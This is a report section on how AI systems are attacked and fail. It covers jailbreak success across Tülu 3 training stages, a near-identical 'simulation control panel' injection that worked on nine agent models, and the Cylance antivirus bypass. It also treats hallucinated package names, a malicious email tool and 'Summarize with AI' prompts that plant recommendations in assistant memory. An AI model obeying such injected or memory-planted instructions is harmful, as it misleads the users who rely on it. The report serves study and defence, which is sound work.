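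The amount of effort allowed to the attacker can also change a comparison between models. Tamber and colleagues attacked two versions of a search model with simple edits. With a limited search, the attack succeeded 72.2 percent of the time against the ordinary version and 9.3 percent against an adversarially trained version. With a more extensive search, the rates rose to 99.7 and 78.0 percent. The trained version was more robust in both tests, but its advantage looked much larger with the limited search. A still more extensive search might have beaten both versions almost every time and hidden the difference.

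### Size and data in vision models

The benefit of size looks clearer in image models. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 of them on images with altered colors, overlaid patterns, pasted objects, noise and changes of artistic style. It measured how often a change made a model misclassify an image it had previously classified correctly. On average, this rate was 13.4 percentage points lower for each tenfold increase in model size and 3.2 points lower for each tenfold increase in training data.

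Larger models are usually trained on more data, so some of the apparent benefit of data could come from size. When Zimmerli and colleagues estimated both effects together, a tenfold increase in size reduced the error rate by 12.5 points, while a tenfold increase in data reduced it by only 0.5 points. The choice of data also seemed to matter. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, was trained on 142 million selected images, while some slightly less robust models were trained on about 155 times as many.

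None of these alterations used the model's gradients to find its weakest point. They mostly tested whether a model can handle unusual images, which is closer to ordinary competence than to resistance against a determined attacker. This helps explain why size seems to help so much here and much less against the edits to reward models, where the attacker kept searching until something worked. Larger models also usually resisted false tool results better in the agent tests by Yang and colleagues, which used false results that the researchers had prepared in advance.

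### One model at successive stages of training

Comparing stages of a single model's training removes differences in size and design. Ehghaghi and colleagues attacked four stages of Tülu 3, the 8-billion-parameter model whose training data is public:

| Training stage | Gradient attack | Rewriting attack | Template attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, trained to predict text | 100% | 100% | 100% |
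| After training on example answers | 31% | 42% | 50% |
| After training on preferred answers | 52% | 75% | 67% |
| After reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards | 54% | 79% | 90% |

The base model fails because it has not learned to refuse. Training on example answers teaches it to refuse, but each later stage weakens that protection. Further optimization made the model easier to exploit, and comparing stages of the same model gives better evidence of cause than any correlation between different models. This weakening resembles the loss of refusals that Asante and colleagues saw after fine-tuning on mathematics and programming.

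But it doesn't show that the model had come to depend on a narrow set of cues. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the preference data contained too few attacks and that the later rewards gave too little weight to refusing. If so, developers could keep training for capability while adding examples that preserve refusals.

Training for safety can also leave gaps. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had received additional reinforcement learning for safety. The additional training lowered the success rate of rewriting attacks from 98 to 75 percent and of template attacks from 86 to 83 percent, but the success rate of the gradient attack rose from 36 to 67 percent. The researchers attribute this to training on attacks in ordinary language, whereas the gradient attack produces odd strings of tokens. A test that used only one of these attacks could have suggested that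 the training worked or that it didn't, depending on the attack.

### The case that specialists are safer

All the comparisons so far are between weaker and stronger models. But some researchers compare general models with specialized ones, and consider the general ones the greater risk. *A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) defines a system as general if outside users can ask it to perform many different tasks. By this definition, a very large and internally complex system can still count as specialized.

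Before making their case, they review arguments for generality, including a statistical one called Stein's paradox. Suppose someone wants to estimate three or more unrelated averages, such as the weight of apples, the height of students and the price of houses. A method that combines all the data has a lower expected total squared error than estimating each average from its own data. By analogy, a model that learns from every field might outperform separate specialists.

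The argument assumes that all the data is safe to learn from. El-Mhamdi and colleagues object that malicious users can more easily poison a combined dataset. In a hypothetical case, an attacker can post on cooking forums but can't alter medical journals. That attacker can't poison a model trained only on the journals, but may be able to influence the medical answers of a model trained on both. El-Mhamdi and colleagues also warn that sharing one system spreads the damage when it fails. The 2023 breach of Microsoft's cloud email service potentially endangered all of its customers, not just the institutions the attackers had targeted.

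None of the comparisons above involved poisoned training data, so they don't test the first point. In practice, that point applies only to specialized models that developers train from scratch. A legal or medical model made by fine-tuning a general one inherits whatever the general model learned, including anything an attacker planted.

The competition gives some support to the second point. One family of nearly identical attacks, in which the attacker told the agent that it was inside a simulation with a control panel, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. If many products use the same few general models, one such attack can affect them all. But specialized systems can share weaknesses too, as the separately developed Go programs did.

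### Specialists and generalists on the same task

The closest matched comparison comes from Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *FLUKE*. They compared three small language models, each fine-tuned for a particular task, with five large general models on the same task. They then reworded the test questions, for example by changing the spelling, switching from active to passive voice or adding a negation, and updated the correct answer where necessary. Their score is

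average of |correctness after the change − correctness before| × 100.

If a model gets 12 of 100 questions right in only one of the two wordings, its score is 12. A lower score means the model is more consistent across wordings. The table gives averages over 17 kinds of rewording for two tasks: finding the names of people, places and other things, and working out whom a pronoun refers to.

| Model | Finding names | Interpreting pronouns |
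|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 7.4 | 12.7 |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | 8.6 | 13.2 |
| T5, fine-tuned | 8.3 | 11.9 |
| GPT-4o | 7.5 | 12.7 |
| Claude 3.5 | 6.7 | 9.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 6.4 | 10.7 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 7.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 13.0 | 10.5 |

The general models were mostly steadier than the specialists at interpreting pronouns, but the two reasoning models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, were less steady than all three specialists at finding names. The specialists were less steady at judging sentiment, but the reasoning models were as unsteady as the specialists at spotting contradictions in dialogue.

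The specialists also used different cues, even though they were fine-tuned on the same task. Changing capital letters hardly affected BERT's ability to find names (a score of 0.9) but affected GPT-2's much more (19.3).

The rewordings in this comparison measure brittleness, not exploitability, because nobody searched for the wording that would fool each model. The score also counts wrong answers that became right. The specialists were much smaller too, and larger size alone can make a model steadier. On grade-school mathematics, where lower scores mean steadier answers, Otmakhova and colleagues found that the average score fell from 10.8 for the Llama model with 8 billion parameters to 4.2 for the one with 70 billion, then rose to 5.5 for the one with 405 billion. Negation remained difficult for all three.

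The vision results also don't isolate the effect of specialization. Zimmerli and colleagues found that models trained on labeled images, the most specialized training in their study, had an average error rate of 34.3 percent, compared with 27.9 percent for models trained to match images with captions. But the models trained on labeled images included some of the smallest, and they concluded that the type of training mattered little.

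A narrow task has one clear advantage: developers can define failure precisely. For example, an unrelated sentence should never make a search result look more relevant, so developers can generate thousands of such cases and train against them. Tamber and colleagues did this with a model that ranks search results. Inserted sentences had raised a passage's score 21.1 percent of the time, and the training cut this to 0.2 percent without reducing the quality of the rankings. It did not protect against simple edits to letters and words, which worked 96.2 percent of the time, up slightly from 94.2 percent.

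A general agent has no equally simple rule, because users sometimes want it to follow instructions in a document. To resist injection, it must learn to judge which instructions to follow. Meta trained one entrant in the competition, SecAlign 70B, specifically to resist injection, yet attacks succeeded against it more often than against the Claude and GPT models.

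## Reports from deployed systems

In July 2019, the Australian security company Skylight Cyber announced that it could get known malware past a commercial antivirus product by adding text from a popular video game. The product, CylancePROTECT, used a neural network to classify programs as malicious or benign. The added text did not change what the malware did, but the network classified most of the altered files as benign.

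The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives two estimates of how often the bypass worked. Skylight reported success with about 85 percent of the malicious files it tested, while Cylance reported 50 percent in its own tests, which may have used different files. CERT concluded that an attacker would need little effort or skill at either rate, because the malware did not have to be rewritten.

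### How the antivirus model went wrong

Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) explains that Cylance's product described each file with 7,000 features and combined them into a score from −1,000 (malicious) to +1,000 (benign). Some features depended on whether the file contained particular pieces of text. Most properties of a program are hard to change without breaking it, but adding text is easy. Adding text to one hacking tool raised its score from −852 to 999. Since nothing else about the tool had changed, this shows that the model relied on the text.

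Skylight's researchers found the weakness through a separate list of exceptions that could override the model's classification for a few dozen families of programs. According to Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019), the company had added these exceptions to avoid false alarms about legitimate software. The researchers did not exploit the list itself, because malware would have had to match a listed program on thousands of features. But one entry was a well-known game, and they guessed that the company had also retrained the main model to classify it as safe. If so, the model might have learned to give the game's text too much weight.

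Statements from both sides fit this guess. The antivirus company's chief scientist, Ryan Permeh, told Vice that in learning the attributes of good files, the model might have overestimated how good they were. Skylight's chief executive, Adi Ashkenazy, said the bias existed because the product had been raising false alarms about games. He expected it to be hard to remove without losing accuracy, while Permeh expected retraining to be quick.

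If Skylight is right, tuning the product for fewer false alarms created the weakness, which would make this the clearest case of its kind in a commercial product. But Skylight inferred the training history from the finished model. Training the model with and without the correction for games, then comparing false alarms and the attack's success, would give better evidence.

BlackBerry Cylance (2019) disputed that the bypass was universal, saying it affected one anti-malware component "in certain circumstances". Skylight had run altered malware on computers protected by the product, and no other component stopped it. Cylance issued a patch on July 21, three days after the announcement. The patch added checks for tampering, changed the model to detect when certain features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. In September, Skylight wrote that the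 method still worked on the home edition and that it had been unable to check the business edition.

CERT treated the flaw as an example of a common weakness in machine learning, relying too heavily on specific details, and did not expect an easy solution. It judged that the remaining features almost certainly still gave attackers enough freedom. It inferred this from attacks on other neural networks, such as face recognition systems, and said it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files makes such attacks harder. It advised customers to add other layers of detection and developers to keep using traditional methods alongside machine learning.

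Skylight had bought the product and studied the model stored inside it. Any customer could have done the same, so the threat model was realistic, but neither Skylight nor CERT reported that criminals had used the method. A later case shows that malware authors do try to influence AI-based security tools. Koi Security, which scans software packages, found a malicious package that posed as a programming tool. Its author had included a sentence, addressed to any AI system that read it, claiming that the code was safe. The sentence had no function in the program, and Koi's scanner flagged the package partly because of it.

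### Hospital markers in medical images

Shortcuts can also cause failures in medicine without any attacker. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on X-rays from two American hospital systems. About 34 percent of the images from one system showed pneumonia, but only about 1 percent from the other did, so a network could do well by recognizing which system an image came from. One clue was the metal marker that technicians place in the picture to show the patient's left or right side, because its style and position differ between hospitals.

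The researchers measured performance as the chance that a network gives a randomly chosen image with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. The network trained on images from both hospital systems reached 0.931 on new images from those systems, but only 0.815 on images from a third. Ranking the images by hospital system alone would have reached 0.861 on the combined data.

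Zech and colleagues also varied the link between hospital and disease. When they selected training images so that pneumonia was equally common in both hospital systems, the network did about as well at the third hospital as on test images selected the same way. When they made pneumonia ten times as common in one system, the network's score on test images selected that way rose, but its score at the third hospital did not. This is good evidence that training for a higher score led the network to use the hospital as a cue. The problem did not show up in the higher score because those test images had the same link between hospital and disease.

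*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) reports a similar problem in networks trained to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The X-rays with and without the disease came from different collections. The networks were nearly perfect on new X-rays from the same collections but much worse on X-rays from other hospitals. Besides the lungs, the networks used the left and right markers and other features at the edges of the picture.

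Both teams studied research models rather than products in clinical use. To exploit such a model, an attacker would have to know which marker it associates with disease and be able to add that marker, either when the picture is taken or by editing the file. The attacker would also need a reason to want a particular diagnosis, such as payment for an unnecessary treatment, and a doctor reviewing the false result would have to accept it. Hospital staff might have the necessary access, but someone who can edit the file could also use the nearly invisible pixel changes that work on other image classifiers. The markers are therefore most useful to an attacker who can influence how the picture is taken but can't edit the file.

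### Malicious tools and packages

Many reports about AI agents describe attacks that did not depend on the model. A useful check is whether the same attack would have worked on an ordinary program or a human developer using the same software.

A malicious email tool reported in September 2025 fails this check. The tool let agents send messages through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. Postmark, an email service, states that someone impersonated it, published 15 harmless versions of the tool, and then added code in version 1.0.16 that secretly copied each email to an outside server. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, confirms that the tool became malicious in that version.

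Koi Security, which discovered the theft, called it the first malicious MCP server found in real use. Koi assumed that a fifth of the package's 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, and so estimated that about 300 organizations were affected and that the server was copying 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. But ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* reports a total of just over 1,643 downloads before the package was removed, about as many as Koi attributes to a single week. The number of victims is therefore very uncertain.

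The model could not detect the theft because the email it sent through the tool arrived as expected and the copy was not visible to it. An ordinary program using the same package would have leaked the same messages. Koi describes developers recommending the tool to their teams, whereas in the laboratory attacks on tool choice, agents chose tools because of manipulative descriptions. This was an ordinary compromise of a supplier, although an agent that sends email all day without supervision can leak more before anyone notices.

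A case from February 2026 involves the model more directly. ReversingLabs, a security company, found a malicious package that an AI coding agent had added to a cryptocurrency trading project. The package was disguised as a data-checking tool and stole secrets that gave attackers access to users' wallets. The record of the change lists Anthropic's Claude Opus as co-author. ReversingLabs tied the campaign to a group linked to North Korea, and The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attackers first uploaded the package in October 2025.

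In this case, attackers got malicious code into a real project through an AI agent's work. But the co-author label doesn't show whether the model chose the malicious package or a person asked for it. The attackers also listed that package as a component of their other packages, which can deceive human developers too. To show that the model was the weak point, researchers would have to give people and models the same programming task and compare how often each installed the package.

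### Package names that models invent

Language models sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist. An attacker can register such a name, upload malware under it and wait for someone to follow the recommendation. Unlike the email theft, this attack exploits the model's own error.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, measured how often five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 named packages that did not exist. He gave each model about 40,000 programming questions and checked every package name against the live Python and JavaScript registries. Between 3.6 and 5.0 percent of the package references were to packages that did not exist when the model named them. An earlier study, using the same questions in 2024, found averages of 5.2 percent for commercial models and 21.7 percent for open ones.

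More capable models therefore don't seem to invent more names, although the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 invented fewer than Claude Sonnet 4.6. The best new model only matched the best one from 2024, so two years of progress had not removed the weakness. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model in the new test, had a rate of 4.8 percent, close to those of the commercial models.

All five models invented 104 of the same package names, and 54 of these differ from a real package's name by one character. Churilov suggests that the models learned the same informal names from public tutorials or extended common naming conventions too far. Either explanation would make these errors similar to shortcuts, since a pattern that usually produces a correct name also produces plausible wrong ones. The overlap would also help attackers, because a package registered under one shared name could reach users of several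 companies' models. Churilov estimates that collecting such names costs about $1,160 in model fees, and registering them is free.

Attackers have so far made little visible use of invented package names. Of the 2,282 names the models invented, people registered 25 within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the others, and researchers also register such names to keep attackers from using them. The models also suggested at least 23 names under which the registries had previously found and removed malware.

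Churilov's list of shared names had been public by accident for most of this period, so he could test whether publishing names attracts registrations. None of the 87 published names had been registered, compared with 2 of 101 similar unpublished names. With groups this small, he could have detected only a large effect.

The best-known campaign of this kind is a doubtful example. In October 2025, Koi Security described PhantomRaven, a set of 126 malicious JavaScript packages with more than 86,000 downloads. The company said the packages used names that AI assistants invent, but gave no example of a model suggesting one. Many of the names were real plugin names without their usual prefix, such as "unused-imports" for "eslint-plugin-unused-imports", which is a mistake a person could easily make too.

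The motive is also disputed. In *The Return of PhantomRaven*, Misal and Raj (2026) reported finding 88 more packages from the same source. They argued that the packages behaved like malware, since they collected more data than a test needs and gave no sign of being research. The packages' author later told them that he had meant no harm and had collected the data to show companies that they were vulnerable. Koi had described the theft of access credentials, but Misal and Raj later wrote that no secrets appeared to have been taken.

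### Errors copied into instructions for agents

A package name invented by a language model can spread when people copy the model's output. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen traced one such name, a combination of two real package names, to instruction files that a language model had written for coding agents in October 2025. By January 2026, people had copied the files into 237 code repositories, apparently without checking that the package existed. Eriksen registered the name before an attacker could.

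His empty package then received one to four downloads a day, whereas unused packages normally receive none after the first day. He attributes these downloads to agents following the instructions. That is plausible, but download counts don't show who made the requests. According to Aikido, the security company where Eriksen works, another researcher ran a similar test by registering an invented name and counted more than 30,000 downloads in three months. The Chinese company Alibaba had copied the false installation command into its public documentation.

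Some websites now publish files that explain their products to AI agents, and these files can contain the same error without a model inventing anything. In August 2026, researchers found that such files on 120 web domains pointed to names that nobody had registered, according to TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code*. The News International's *AI coding agents can be tricked in under an hour, researchers find* (2026) reports that after the researchers registered one of the names, a large American company's coding agent contacted their server in less than an hour. The agent relied on documentation that was reasonable to trust, and a developer who followed the same page would have made the same mistake. The agent's speed and lack of caution may increase the danger, but this test did not compare it with people.

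### Hidden requests for favorable recommendations

Companies have also tried to get AI assistants to promote them. Microsoft (2026) found websites with "Summarize with AI" buttons that opened the visitor's assistant with a prewritten prompt. The prompt contained a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. If the assistant stored this instruction in its memory, it could favor the company in later, unrelated conversations.

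Microsoft counted more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. These were real attempts, made for commercial gain, to exploit an assistant's reliance on its stored memory. The assistant may not distinguish a preference that the user expressed from one that a website supplied. A person who read the prompt would probably recognize it as advertising.

The count covers companies that tried this and doesn't measure how often it changed a recommendation. The assistant weighs a stored request to favor one company against everything else it knows or finds, which was not true of the false search results in the agent experiments. The dependence also comes from giving the assistant a memory, which developers could restrict by having the assistant ask the user before it stores an instruction from a link.

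### Why these cases don't give a rate

Case reports omit attacks that nobody noticed or disclosed, and researchers who find weaknesses may not report them through the usual channels. Skylight's technical chief, Shahar Zini, said in SecurityWeek's *Researchers Claim They Bypassed Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus* that his company considered its finding a bypass, not a software vulnerability, and that bypasses are less commonly disclosed. The CERT note lists no CVE number, so a search of CVE, the standard catalog of vulnerabilities, could miss the case.

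Other counts are too high because they include demonstrations. OpenSourceMalware, which tracks malicious packages, says that bug-bounty researchers, who earn rewards for finding weaknesses, were responsible for 25 to 41 percent of the malicious packages entering the OSV database between October 2024 and January 2025. Headlines can also make demonstrations look like attacks. *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* (Kovacs, 2026) describes researchers who used invented names to run their own code through popular AI assistants, not criminals who had built a botnet (a network of hijacked computers).

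Incident databases can add errors of their own. In OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), a summary labeled as AI-generated gives the number of companies involved as more than 50. Microsoft had found more than 50 prompts but only 31 companies.

Case reports rarely cover systems that withstood an attack. Skylight chose Cylance because it was a leading product that anyone could buy, and did not test competing products. Skylight's researchers believed that similar products had similar weaknesses, but Vice noted that some of those products relied less on machine learning. The case therefore can't show whether products that depend more on machine learning are easier to fool.

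Churilov's study unusually starts from a complete list of the names that his models invented, so it can report that about 1 percent were later registered. It doesn't count how many people or agents installed the packages. Ordinary attacks on software registries can be much larger. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* describes a single campaign in August 2026 with 846 malicious components, compared with 25 registrations of any kind among Churilov's names.
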